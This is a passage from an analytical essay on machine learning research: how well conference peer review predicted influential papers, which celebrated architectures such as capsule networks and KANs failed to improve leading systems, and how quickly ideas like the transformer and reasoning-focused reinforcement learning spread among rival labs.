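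Google was well placed to act, because its researchers had written or co-written most of these papers. The field quickly took up part of the idea. *NN Inner Monologue* reports that by 2023 training on written-out reasoning was standard and had produced large gains. OpenAI, which had published the work on verifiers in 2021, was the first to announce a model that showed how much reinforcement learning could improve this kind of reasoning. The company hid o1's raw chains of thought from users and listed competitive advantage among its reasons, so by then it understood the idea's value.

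## How well does peer review spot the ideas that will matter?

NeurIPS accepted the chain-of-thought prompting paper in 2022, and most of the other ideas behind current AI also passed peer review. At the large machine learning conferences, about three specialists read and score each submission without knowing who wrote it. An area chair weighs the reviews and recommends a decision, and more senior organisers settle difficult cases. About a quarter of submissions get in, most of them only as posters. The organisers choose a few for a short or full talk.

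Acceptance doesn't show much foresight, because conferences accept so many papers. NeurIPS accepted 2,334 in 2021, according to *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, who ran the programme that year. Selection for a talk is stronger evidence. The table shows how conferences presented seven influential papers. Most of the data come from *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* (2025), which counts decisions and citations at three leading conferences.

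| Idea | Conference | Presentation |
|---|---|---|
| Attention for translation | ICLR 2015 | Talk |
| Adam | ICLR 2015 | Poster |
| Transformer | NeurIPS 2017 | Short talk |
| AdamW | ICLR 2019 | Poster, after an earlier rejection |
| GPT-3 | NeurIPS 2020 | Full talk |
| Vision Transformer | ICLR 2021 | Full talk |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | NeurIPS 2022 | Poster |

Four of the seven papers got a talk, whereas NeurIPS gave talks to fewer than one in seven of its accepted papers in 2021. The organisers seem to have done better than chance at spotting important papers, but seven papers picked in hindsight are weak evidence, and ICLR 2015 gave talks to a relatively large share of its papers.

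### Rejected papers that became famous

The best-known rejection is that of word2vec, a Google program that learns a vector for each word by predicting which words appear near each other. Words with similar uses end up with similar vectors, and taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". Tomas Mikolov, who invented word2vec, said the first ICLR conference rejected the original paper in 2013, according to CIIRC, the Prague research institute where he later led a team. He said this made him think about how hard it is for reviewers to predict a paper's impact. *From "Strong Reject" to AI Revolution*, a post on the computer science forum CSPaper, reports that the ratings included "strong reject" and that some researchers dismissed word vectors as a "hack".

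ICLR 2013 rejected the word2vec paper, *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Chen and colleagues, 2013), from its main conference but accepted it as a workshop poster. This was a fairly mild rejection, since the organisers accepted 23 of the 67 submissions for the main conference, moved 32 to a workshop and turned down only 12 completely (Paper Copilot, *ICLR 2013 Venue Overview*). NeurIPS accepted the follow-up paper later that year and gave it a Test of Time award in 2023. One reviewer, whose report NeurIPS has published, called the follow-up "a good paper" and thought its faster training was enough to justify it. The reviewer treated the discovery that word vectors can be meaningfully added together as a nice extra.

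Mikolov doesn't say what the ICLR reviewers objected to, so it's hard to judge how fair they were. He credits part of word2vec's success to the release of open-source code, which reviewers couldn't have judged from the paper. Word2vec's effect on AI capabilities is also debatable. Mikolov thinks large language models would have developed more slowly without it, but he isn't neutral, and today's models learn their own word vectors during training.

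According to Joanne's *Rejection ≠ Failure*, another post on CSPaper, NeurIPS rejected "Deeply-supervised nets", by Chen-Yu Lee, Saining Xie and colleagues, despite review scores of 8, 8 and 7. The paper proposed giving the middle layers of a network their own training signal, which helps the early layers learn. AISTATS, a smaller conference, published it in 2015 and gave it a Test of Time award in 2025, by which time it had over 3,000 citations.

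The dates suggest that NeurIPS rejected the paper in 2014. All three reviewers had favoured accepting it, scoring it 7 ("Good paper, accept") or 8 ("a very good paper, a clear accept") on that year's ten-point scale. The organisers must have overruled them or preferred other papers. The loss to AI capabilities was probably small, because residual connections dealt with much the same training problem more thoroughly later in 2015.

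The most recent of these cases is Mamba, which ICLR rejected in 2024. Mamba updates a running summary as it reads instead of comparing every word with every other, as a transformer does, so ten times as much text takes only ten times as much work. CSPaper user river wrote that the decision surprised many researchers because Mamba seemed able to rival transformers on language. NeurIPS gave a spotlight to VMamba, a version for images, the same year. It is too early to call the rejection a mistake. Most leading models still rely on the transformer, and most proposed improvements to it have failed in fair tests, so reviewers had good reason to be sceptical of a replacement.

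People read all of these papers anyway, partly because machine learning researchers usually post their work online without waiting for a conference. These examples include only papers that were overlooked and later succeeded, so they can't show how often reviewers are wrong.

### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014 the NeurIPS programme chairs, Corinna Cortes and Neil Lawrence, tested how much a decision depended on who reviewed the paper. They divided the reviewers into two committees and had both independently judge about a tenth of the 1,678 submissions, picked at random (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021, *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*). NeurIPS accepted one of these papers if either committee wanted it.

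Beygelzimer and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 with more papers. For each chosen paper, they recruited twice the usual number of reviewers, split them at random between two copies, and didn't tell them about the other copy.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Both committees accepted | 22 | 99 |
| Only one committee accepted | 43 | 203 |
| Neither accepted | 101 | 580 |
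| Rate of disagreement | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected by chance | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee turned down | 49% | 51% |

The chance figure assumes that two committees accept the same share of papers by lottery. If each accepts a share *p*, they disagree on a share 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is 35.1% when *p* is 0.227. The real committees disagreed less often than that, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. The 2014 estimate of that share is uncertain because it is based on so few papers, and Cortes and Lawrence put the plausible range at roughly 38% to 64%. The 2021 result suggests that one half is about right.

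Agreement was worst for the papers that the committees liked most. In 2021, six papers were recommended for a full talk by one committee, and the other committee offered each of them only a poster. Including short talks, the committees chose 29 and 25 papers and had three in common, which was only 8% better than chance. If reviewers could reliably recognise the few ideas that will matter most, they should have agreed on these papers. The organisers also consider whether a talk will interest a broad audience, so some of the disagreement may have been about taste.

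Two committees can disagree without either making a mistake. In a blog post about the experiment, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) reported a survey of the area chairs whose committees had disagreed. In 48% of the answers, the area chair said the paper could have gone either way. In 45%, the chair stood by their own committee, and in only 7% the chair thought the other one had been right. Sometimes one committee had found an incorrect proof or a very similar earlier paper that the other had missed.

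Cortes and Lawrence also used a model that splits each score into the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general leniency, and the reviewer's own opinion of that paper. The fitted variances were 1.28 for quality, 0.24 for leniency and 1.27 for opinion. With leniency removed, about half of the remaining variation in scores came from opinions that other reviewers didn't share.

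The model may even understate the noise. It implies a correlation of 1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27), or 0.50, between two reviewers' scores. Averaging three reviewers' scores should cancel out much of the personal opinion and raise the correlation to about 0.75, but the measured correlation between the two committees' average scores was only 0.55. This suggests that reviewers on the same committee influence one another, so averaging their scores removes less of the personal opinion than it would if they judged independently. Cortes and Lawrence, however, take the 0.55 as support for their model.

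*The Review Lottery* (2026) estimated the noise in ICLR's peer review by simulating pairs of committees from past reviews. With three reviewers on each committee, the simulated disagreement for 2021 matched the 23.0% that NeurIPS had measured.

### Review scores and later citations

Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly and still be wrong, for example if both chose papers by counting the references in each one. So in 2021 they looked up the number of citations to the 414 papers accepted in 2014, and to the 680 of the 1,264 rejected papers that they could trace. To keep a few famous papers from dominating, they used the base-10 logarithm of 1 plus the number of citations, which turns 9 citations into 1, 99 into 2 and 999 into 3.

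| What reviewers rated | Papers | Correlation with later citations |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | Accepted | 0.05 |
| Quality, from 1 to 10 | Rejected | 0.22 |
| Potential for major impact, yes or no | Accepted | 0.16 |
| Confidence in their own review | Accepted | 0.25 |

A correlation of 0.05 is indistinguishable from zero. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers were good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers.

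The lack of a visible relation between quality scores and citations among accepted papers is weaker evidence against peer review than it seems. Nearly all of these papers had high scores, and a relation that holds across the full range of scores can disappear within a narrow one. But even among rejected papers, quality scores accounted for only about 5% of the variation in citations.

NeurIPS had asked reviewers whether each paper was different enough to have a major impact on part of the community. Their answers predicted citations a little better than the quality scores did, but the two committees' answers were only weakly correlated (0.27). Reviewers' confidence scores predicted citations best, although nobody had intended them as a forecast. Cortes and Lawrence suspect that clear writing makes reviewers more confident and also attracts more citations.

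### Talks, posters and obscurity

Reviewers look better in larger samples. *ICLR, NeurIPS & ICML Conference Analysis* covers about 28,000 papers from ICLR, which publishes its rejected submissions, and about 31,000 accepted papers from NeurIPS.

| Decision | ICLR, average citations | ICLR, median | NeurIPS, average citations | NeurIPS, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full talk | 452.9 | 23.5 | 390.4 | 54 |
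| Short talk | 84.0 | 15 | 192.9 | 13 |
| Poster | 121.6 | 12 | 109.8 | 14 |
| Rejected | 23.7 | 1 | – | – |

Reviewers were evidently right about most of the papers that ICLR rejected. At least half of those papers had no more than one citation, and rejected papers received only about 22% of the citations in the ICLR sample despite making up 61% of its papers. Papers chosen for full talks were cited much more on average than posters.

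Short talks at ICLR averaged fewer citations than posters. At NeurIPS they averaged more, but without the transformer paper, which has 184,033 citations, their average falls from 193 to about 124, not far above that of posters. ICLR's most cited poster in the analysis is the word2vec paper, which the reviewers had sent to the workshop. The conference's most cited rejected paper has 19,629 citations, more than twice as many as any of its short talks.

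The citation gap between accepted and rejected papers also overstates how well reviewers spot important work. The analysis pools all years, so many of the rejected papers had little time to collect citations. Acceptance itself brings readers, and a talk brings more, so the decision caused some of the gap.

### What reviewers judge and what citations count

Conference reviewers are not asked to forecast AI capabilities. Under the 2014 NeurIPS instructions, they were to consider whether a paper was technically sound, clear, original and significant. Significance included whether others were likely to use the ideas and whether the work improved on the state of the art "in a demonstrable way". The instructions did not cover how a method would behave in networks that didn't exist yet, which is what mattered most for Adam.

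Citations are also a poor measure of a paper's importance for AI capabilities. The second most cited paper from NeurIPS 2017, with 36,005 citations, introduced a way to explain a model's predictions, which doesn't improve them. Muon appeared in a blog post, so conference reviewers never had a chance to assess it.

*APRES* (2026) uses a citation count from the search engine Semantic Scholar that leaves out passing mentions. Across 26,707 recent papers from ICLR and NeurIPS, the average was 2.07 such citations per paper. This count is closer to a measure of use than total citations are, but most recent papers score so low that it can hardly separate them. It also doesn't distinguish methods that improve AI systems from methods that help people study them.

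Reviewers may also prefer papers that look familiar. *Textual analysis of artificial intelligence manuscripts* (Vincent-Lamarre and Larivière, 2019) compared the text of about 12,000 accepted and rejected AI manuscripts. The accepted ones resembled one another more, cited more of the same work and used more jargon. The preference was slight, since similarity explained 1% of the variation or less. It may even have helped capabilities in this period, because neural network terms were associated with acceptance, and terms from logic and symbolic methods with rejection.

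### Authors and language models as judges

Authors may be better than reviewers at predicting which of their papers will matter. At ICML 2023, another leading conference, researchers who had submitted several papers ranked them. *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) found that these rankings predicted citations better than either the review scores or the final decisions. Among papers with similar review scores, those their authors ranked highly received significantly more citations. Of the 22 submissions that collected more than 150 citations, ICML accepted 15 and rejected 7, almost a third. The reviewers still did much better than chance with these papers, since such conferences reject about three quarters of submissions.

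The authors' advantage may not come only from foresight, since they can promote their favourite papers and build on them in later work. They also overestimate their chances of acceptance. In a NeurIPS 2021 survey, the median author expected a 70% chance when the true rate was about 26%. Co-authors who ranked the same papers disagreed about which was better roughly a third of the time. An author's ranking of several projects is therefore probably more useful than their opinion of any one project.

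Language models can now imitate reviewers quite well. *PaperScorer* (2026) trained models to predict a conference's decision from the paper alone, and they did well when given images of the pages, which preserve layout and figures. When Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used these predictions to help it review papers, the accuracy of its decisions rose from 63.0% to 70.6%. For comparison, the two NeurIPS committees of 2021 agreed 77% of the time, although on a different mix of papers. *PaperScorer* warns that its score is not a "universal measure of scientific value". A model trained to predict reviewers' decisions will also learn to reject the papers that reviewers wrongly reject.

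Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, trained a model to predict citations instead. They started with a language model of 7 billion weights, taught it to write reviews, and then used GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. The model rates a paper *r* on a scale of 1 to 10, and the target *t* is the paper's citation count divided by 5, up to a maximum of 10. The reward is

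10 − 1.8 |*r* − *t*|

with a bonus of 4 if the paper received more than 150 citations and the model rated it at least 7. A paper with 20 citations has a target of 4, so a rating of 6 earns 6.4.

| Papers | Reviewers' correlation with citations | Model's correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 most cited accepted papers | 0.18 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 most cited papers rejected and later published elsewhere | 0.49 | 0.78 |

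For accepted papers, the correlation between reviewers' scores and citations is low, as it was in the 2014 data. The correlation of 0.49 for rejected papers is hard to believe, because reviewers gave the hundred most cited of these papers an average score of 5.32 and the hundred least cited 5.06. That difference is much smaller than such a correlation would normally produce.

Rasool and colleagues also report that their model rated 10.2% of the high-impact rejected papers 7 or higher, compared with 1.8% for human reviewers. But the model's ratings of the rejected papers averaged almost a point higher than the reviewers' ratings, so it would have reached 7 more often even if it couldn't tell good papers from bad ones. "High-impact" is also a generous label, since the hundred least cited papers in the group averaged 5.8 citations. And the underlying language model's training text may have included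 discussion of the successful papers, in which case its forecasts would rely partly on recall.

The higher correlation for accepted papers is more promising, because reviewers do worst at judging those papers. But the model learned to predict citations, so it would probably rate a popular method for explaining predictions as highly as a better optimizer. It also needs the finished paper, while an official deciding whether to approve a project would have only the proposal.

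## Which celebrated advances failed to raise AI capabilities?

Experts also praise ideas that do little for the strongest AI systems. In 2018 NeurIPS gave a best-paper award to neural ordinary differential equations, but the developers of leading language models do not appear to have adopted them. Capsule networks, neural Turing machines, neural architecture search and Kolmogorov-Arnold networks caused similar excitement between 2014 and 2024. All five ideas worked in their inventors' experiments, and researchers still use several of them, but they did much less for leading systems than their admirers expected.

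### Capsule networks

*Dynamic Routing Between Capsules* (Sabour, Frosst and Hinton, 2017) introduced a new design for computer vision at the same conference that accepted the transformer paper. The design was meant to fix a weakness of convolutional networks, which recognise an object anywhere in a picture but need many more examples to recognise it from new angles.

A capsule is a group of units that produces a vector. The vector's length, which a formula keeps below 1, represents the probability that a particular object or part is present, and its direction represents properties such as width and slant. Each capsule multiplies its vector by learned weights to predict the vector of every larger object that its part might belong to. The network then sends more of the capsule's output to the objects whose vectors match the capsule's predictions.

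Suppose a capsule has detected a stroke that could belong to a 4 or a 9. It starts by splitting its output equally between the two. If its prediction matches the emerging 4 with a score of 2 and the emerging 9 with a score of 0, softmax changes the shares to 0.88 and 0.12. If the next round gives the same scores, the totals are 4 and 0, and the shares become 0.98 and 0.02.

On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the capsule network misread 0.25% of the test images, compared with 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many weights. On pairs of overlapping digits, the capsule network's error rate was 5.2% and the convolutional network's was 8.1%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, seven capsule networks combined got 10.6% wrong, about the same as the first convolutional networks tested on it. Sabour and her co-authors blamed the varied backgrounds, because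 capsules tend to account for everything in an image. They expected capsules to need "a lot more small insights" before they could beat the established technology.

Routing also required a lot of computation. The digit network had 1,152 capsules, each making one prediction for each of 10 digits, or 11,520 vectors per image. With ImageNet's 1,000 categories, the same capsules would produce 1.15 million vectors, even if the images were no larger. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) said the computation needed for routing had kept capsules from being used on tasks of that size. *DeepCaps* (2019) noted that the original method connects every capsule in one layer to every capsule in the next, which makes deep networks impractical, and proposed a local version that needs less computation. Theorists were still studying the method in *The Convergence of Dynamic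 Routing between Capsules* (2025), but by then the Vision Transformer had become the main alternative to convolutional networks.

### Neural Turing machines

*Neural Turing Machines* (Graves, Wayne and Danihelka, 2014), published a month after the Montreal group's paper on attention, described a neural network with an external memory stored as a table of numbers. The network reads by attention over the table's rows and writes by changing every row a little, weighted in a similar way, so ordinary training can teach it what to store and when to look it up.

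The DeepMind team showed that the neural Turing machine could learn to copy, sort and recall lists from examples alone. An LSTM without the external memory performed poorly on longer inputs, according to *A Critical Review of Recurrent Neural Networks for Sequence Learning* (2015). In *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines*, Zaremba and Sutskever (2015) called the machine more expressive than all previously considered models. They saw it as part of an effort to build models that use outside tools, such as databases, search engines and theorem verifiers. In 2016 DeepMind published a successor, the differentiable neural computer, in *Nature*.

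Other researchers found the successor, the differentiable neural computer, hard to train. *Robust and Scalable Differentiable Neural Computer for Question Answering* (2018) reported slow, unstable training and results that depended heavily on the random starting weights. In *Analysing Mathematical Reasoning Abilities of Neural Models* (2019), the differentiable neural computer reached only 10% accuracy on a set of mathematics problems after a day of training, although the researchers tried many memory sizes. Most other models reached that accuracy in under an hour. The design also shares a handicap of recurrent networks, which must compute their steps one at a time.

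*Transformers are Stateless Differentiable Neural Computers* (2026) argues that a transformer layer is equivalent to a differentiable neural computer without the recurrence, whose memory is written once and then only read. The idea's defenders can say that it survived in this form, but a mathematical resemblance doesn't show that one design led to the other. Today's AI agents have achieved Zaremba and Sutskever's broader aim in a different way, by writing text commands to use search engines and proof checkers.

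### Neural ordinary differential equations

A residual network with many layers changes its input in many small steps. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, replaced the steps with continuous change. A small network *f* gives the rate at which the state *z* is changing,

d*z*/d*t* = *f*(*z*, *t*)

and a standard numerical solver works out where the state ends up. For a simple case, take *f* = −*z* and start at *z* = 1. The exact answer at *t* = 1 is 0.368. The simplest solver gets 0 with one step, 0.25 with two, 0.316 with four and 0.349 with ten. Each step does the work of one residual layer, and a more sophisticated solver chooses the number of steps itself.

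Training an ordinary deep network takes more memory as layers are added, because the computer has to store every layer's output. Chen and colleagues' method needed a constant amount of memory, and it could also use more computation on harder inputs and trade precision for speed.

But every step requires another run of *f*, and the steps must run in order. *Learning Differential Equations that are Easy to Solve* (2020) found the approach often slower than a fixed-depth network, because the developer can't control how many steps the solver takes. *Opening the Blackbox* (2021) lists the areas where the approach has advantages, including measurements taken at irregular times and density estimation, which means learning how probable each possible data point is.

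In 2022 Ricky Chen and others introduced flow matching, which trains the same kind of density model without the heavy computation of running the solver during training. The image generator Stable Diffusion 3 uses a closely related method. So the award looks more justified for image generation than for language, although the most useful version of these models dropped the original training procedure.

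### Kolmogorov-Arnold networks

An ordinary network layer, often called a multilayer perceptron or MLP, has an adjustable weight on each connection and a fixed curve, the activation function, at each unit. In a Kolmogorov-Arnold network (KAN), each connection has its own adjustable curve, and the units only add. Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in 1957 that any continuous function of several variables can be built from addition and functions of one variable. Multiplication, for example, needs only squares and sums:

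2*xy* = (*x* + *y*)<sup>2</sup> − (*x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup>)

With *x* = 3 and *y* = 4, that is 49 − 25 = 24.

In 1989 Tomaso Poggio of MIT and a co-author dismissed the theorem as irrelevant to learning because its one-variable functions can be too jagged to learn. Ziming Liu, an MIT student, tried it anyway in January 2024. According to Quanta Magazine's *Novel Architecture Makes Neural Networks More Understandable* (2024), Liu's two-layer prototypes performed poorly until his adviser, Max Tegmark, suggested adding layers.

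In April 2024, *KAN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues) presented Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) as a way of "further improving today's deep learning models" and reported that they could match or beat much larger networks. In one test, a KAN with about 200 parameters predicted a property of mathematical knots with 81.6% accuracy, while DeepMind's earlier MLP had scored 78% with about 300,000. The paper was cited 75 times in about three months. Alan Yuille, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, called KANs "an exciting, novel alternative", and Scientific American's *An Alternative to Conventional Neural Networks* reported that they surpassed conventional networks in many respects.

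*KAN or MLP* (Yu, Yu and Wang, July 2024) compared the two designs with equal numbers of parameters or equal compute. The MLP did better on six of eight general machine learning datasets, all eight image datasets and both audio datasets. The KAN fit formulas better in seven of eight comparisons at equal parameters, but the two were about level at equal compute. When Yu and colleagues gave the MLP the KAN's type of adjustable curve, it matched or beat the KAN on every formula. So the useful part of the KAN was the curve, which doesn't require the rest of the design.

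The formulas for parameter and FLOP counts show why Kolmogorov–Arnold networks (KANs) are hard to scale. With typical curves (cubic, in five segments), a KAN layer has about 11 parameters per connection and needs about 262 FLOP, while a layer in a multilayer perceptron (MLP) has one parameter per connection and needs 2 FLOP. A KAN can only compete if it needs far fewer connections, which happens when a short formula describes the data.

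Results from 2026 are mixed. *Is the Statistical Advantage Worth the Cost?* (2026) found KANs more accurate on 9 of 12 classification datasets. In *Kolmogorov Arnold networks (KAN) for aerodynamic prediction* (2026), the best MLP was slightly but consistently more accurate, while the best KAN was much smaller and quicker to train. *Neural variational Skyrmions as a topological benchmark* (2026) may explain some of the disagreement. On a physics problem where lower energy is better, a KAN's energy was 0.0009 lower than that of an MLP with default settings, but a better activation function and learning rate for the MLP reduced the gap to less than 0.0001. KANs found a good solution more often than MLPs after the same number of training passes, but not after the same training time.

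Liu's group has narrowed its claims. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) admitted in the ICLR version that KANs could be slower to train, and a later abstract of *KAN* limited the advantage to "small-scale AI + Science tasks". Liu explained in a note with the software on PyPI, a public library of Python code, that the design was meant for quite small examples from mathematics and physics. KANs are still useful for such problems. IAIFI, a physics and AI institute to which several of the inventors belong, reports that a newer version can rediscover conserved quantities and other laws from data.

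### Neural architecture search and the well-tuned LSTM

Neural architecture search was meant to replace the experts who design networks. In 2016 Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google trained one network to propose designs for others. They trained each proposed design and used its accuracy to reward the network that proposed it. The first methods took thousands of GPU days. Google Brain's review of its work in 2017 began with this line of research.

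One product of the search was a new recurrent cell for language models. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017) compared it with the 1997 LSTM and with recurrent highway networks, a newer human design. They used an automatic tuner to find the best settings for each model, running up to thousands of trials. The table shows perplexity for models with 24 to 28 million weights. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

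| Design | Penn Treebank, earlier published result | Penn Treebank, after tuning | WikiText-2, after tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 |
| Recurrent highway network | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 |
| Cell found by search | 64.0 | 59.7 | 69.8 |

The LSTM ranked last in the published results but first when all the models were tuned equally. Melis and colleagues estimated that a gap of 1.0 was too large to be chance. The settings mattered as much as the design. An LSTM tuned for Penn Treebank scored 76.3 on WikiText-2, and tuning it for WikiText-2 lowered its score to 65.9. The cell that Zoph and Le found by automated search came closest to the LSTM on Penn Treebank, the dataset they had used for the search, so it may have been overfitted to that dataset. *An Analysis of Neural Language Modeling at Multiple Scales* (2018) reports a second group's similar finding that a well-tuned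 LSTM could beat more complex designs.

In July 2017, a month after the transformer paper, Melis and colleagues reported that well-tuned LSTMs outperformed newer recurrent designs. They were right about the designs they tested, but transformers soon replaced the LSTM in language modeling.

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked whether search methods found better network designs than random choice. Earlier papers had compared their methods with as few as one or eight randomly chosen designs. Li and Talwalkar gave random search the same two GPU days as DARTS, a leading method. To try more than 300 designs in that time, they trained each one briefly, kept the best quarter for four times as much training, and repeated.

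On Penn Treebank, their random search reached a perplexity of 56.4. DARTS did slightly better at 55.7. ENAS, another leading method, had reported 56.3, but they could not reproduce that figure. A variant of random search in which all the designs shared one set of weights scored 55.5, then 56.5 with different random seeds, so the differences between these search methods were no bigger than the difference between two runs of one method. An LSTM with a human-designed output layer had already scored 54.4. Of 12 papers that introduced search methods at leading conferences in 2018 and 2019, none included everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

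### Why the gains disappeared

Researchers can produce weak baselines without being dishonest. They spend months tuning their own method and usually copy the settings of the older one, which Melis and colleagues considered nearly unavoidable. This gives the new method an advantage that disappears once someone tunes both.

Google's 2021 study *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* tested more than 40 transformer modifications under the same settings. It trained models of about 223 million weights and measured their prediction error, then their scores on several language tasks. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, had a slightly higher prediction error than the original transformer (1.863 against 1.838) and scored lower on summarising news (10.76 against 17.78), though it did better on two other tasks.

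Fixed settings may disadvantage a method that needs different ones, so the team tried 25 configurations of one disappointing design, the Universal Transformer. Only two improved on its first result, and the best still performed worse than the ordinary transformer. The team also asked the inventors of 12 modifications to check its code, and the six who replied all confirmed it was correct. The changes that did help were mostly minor, or added weights or running time, or came from the codebase the team used for the test. The changes from that codebase suggest that some gains depended on details of the original software.

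One of the minor changes was SwiGLU, a formula for the feed-forward network that Noam Shazeer proposed in 2020 and that few people outside the field have heard of. It lowered the error to 1.789 and raised the average on a set of language-understanding tasks from 71.66 to 76.00, with no loss of speed. In 2026, Zhao and colleagues used it in the standard model they compared newer ideas against.

Small datasets made it easier to overrate new designs. MNIST has 60,000 training images, and Penn Treebank is tiny by the standards of language models. Researchers could test an idea on such datasets in days, but a design could succeed by suiting one simple kind of data. Capsule networks, KANs and neural Turing machines then needed too much computation to succeed on larger tasks. Their inventors often compared models by parameter count, which favored designs that do a lot of computation with few parameters.

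### How final are these verdicts?

Neural networks fell out of favour twice, after 1969 and again in the 1990s, before results in image recognition in 2012 won over most sceptics. Poggio's dismissal of the Kolmogorov-Arnold theorem stood for 35 years and was at least partly wrong. In 2017, Sabour and her co-authors compared capsules to recurrent networks for speech recognition around 2000, which took more than a decade to overtake the established method. By that comparison, capsules still have a few years to do the same, though nine years of work have not brought them close.

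Researchers who compare ideas on a common test can also reject one too quickly. In 2026 Moonshot's Kimi team proposed replacing the transformer's residual connections with attention over earlier layers. Zhao and colleagues tested a variant, which lowered scores on their benchmarks by six percentage points. A laboratory that tuned the idea for its own, larger models might get a different result.

Still, these cases show that expert enthusiasm is a poor basis for deciding which research to restrict. Someone relying on Google Brain's January 2018 review would have ranked automated design first and attention level with capsules. KANs attracted excitement in 2024 but have so far mattered mainly for small scientific problems, while SwiGLU was already in widely used language models despite receiving almost no publicity.

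## How fast does an idea spread once its importance is recognized?

Developers could try SwiGLU by changing one formula, so it spread with little publicity. Ideas that take more money or effort to try usually spread only after a striking result convinces rivals. The time between that result and adoption by rivals matters most to anyone who hopes to restrict an idea, because few people know before the result that there is anything to restrict.

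### Three dates for six ideas

For each idea, the table gives the date it first appeared, the date of the first result that made its importance clear, and the date by which rivals were using it widely. The last two dates are judgments, so the delays in months are approximate.

| Idea | First published | Convincing result | Wide use by rivals | Delay before the result | Delay after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
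| Attention | September 2014 | July 2015 (translation on a par with phrase-based systems) | Late 2016 | 10 | 16 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | October 2018 (BERT) | Late 2019 | 16 | 12 |
| Scaling laws | December 2017 | May 2020 (GPT-3) | December 2021 | 29 | 19 |
| Writing out reasoning | May 2017 | January 2022 (chain-of-thought prompting) | Early 2023 | 56 | 12 |
| Reinforcement learning for reasoning | March 2022 | September 2024 (o1) | February 2025 | 30 | 5 |
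| Muon | October 2024 | February 2025 (Moonshot's tests) | July 2025 | 4 | 5 |

The longest delays came before recognition. Written-out reasoning took more than four years to produce a convincing result. After such a result, no idea took more than 19 months to spread, and the two most recent took about five months.

How quickly a recognized idea spreads seems to depend on what rivals must buy or build to use it. Scaling laws took longest because rivals had to train a model of GPT-3's size. DeepMind had done so by the end of 2021, as had Microsoft and NVIDIA, working together. Attention took 16 months to reach Google's translation service because engineers had to replace the whole system. Reinforcement learning spread faster than scaling laws because by 2024 the leading laboratories already had the chips, base models and staff it required.

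The starting date of each interval is the least certain. A forerunner of Muon appeared in 2015, and counting from it would lengthen Muon's interval from four months to almost a decade. GPT-3 users were prompting the model to write out its steps by July 2020, which would shorten that technique's interval from 56 months to 18. Companies that don't disclose their optimizers may also have adopted Muon without outsiders knowing.

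### Copying AlphaFold 2 and o1

DeepMind showed AlphaFold 2 in late 2020 at CASP14, a contest in which programs predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins from their chemical sequences. It was far more accurate than any other entry, but DeepMind published no paper on it for more than seven months. Baek, DiMaio and colleagues (2021), in *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network*, list the five things scientists learned at the conference:

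- AlphaFold 2 started from the sequences of related proteins, not from statistics computed from them.
- It used attention in place of convolution.
- It passed information back and forth between two tracks, one for the sequence and one for a map of distances within the protein.
- A further network refined the positions of the atoms directly.
- DeepMind trained the whole system together, from the final shape back to the input.

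That left out the exact design, the training objective and the training tricks, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026).

Baek's group, at the University of Washington, tried many ways of combining the five ideas. Its first two-track network did considerably better than the group's own earlier method, which had come second to AlphaFold 2. Adding a third track for positions in space improved the results again. By 15 May 2021 the group had entered the program, RoseTTAFold, in a continuous public test, and over the next five weeks it beat every other server on 69 medium and hard proteins.

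RoseTTAFold was less accurate than AlphaFold 2, the system it copied. Epoch AI puts the average match with the true structures at 80.3% for RoseTTAFold and 90.2% for AlphaFold 2, and estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half the training compute. UW Medicine's *Accurate protein structure prediction now accessible to all* says the group had "largely recreated" DeepMind's performance, which is fair if "largely" allows for that gap in accuracy. The group had finished second in the contest, which made it the best prepared in the world to copy AlphaFold 2, and a less expert team might have needed DeepMind's paper to do it.

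OpenAI disclosed little about o1 beyond its use of large-scale reinforcement learning. DeepSeek released R1, its own reasoning model, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, and Anthropic and xAI had released theirs by the end of February 2025. Epoch AI estimates R1's training compute at 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP and guesses that o1 used ten times as much. It also reports a rumour that Anthropic had reproduced the method within about two weeks of the o1 announcement.

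These months probably understate OpenAI's lead, because it must have had o1 working for some time before announcing it. DeepSeek had also already published GRPO, the algorithm it used for R1, in February 2024, before o1 was public. So R1 is a case of a rival learning that an approach similar to its own worked.

### How ideas travel

Papers are still a major way that ideas spread. Of the 17 pre-training innovations that Barnett catalogued in DeepSeek-V3, 12 came from outside DeepSeek. Developers tend to cite their own work, so the true outside share may be higher. Open code and weights, such as Google's transformer code and the weights of R1, save other developers from having to reconstruct the work themselves.

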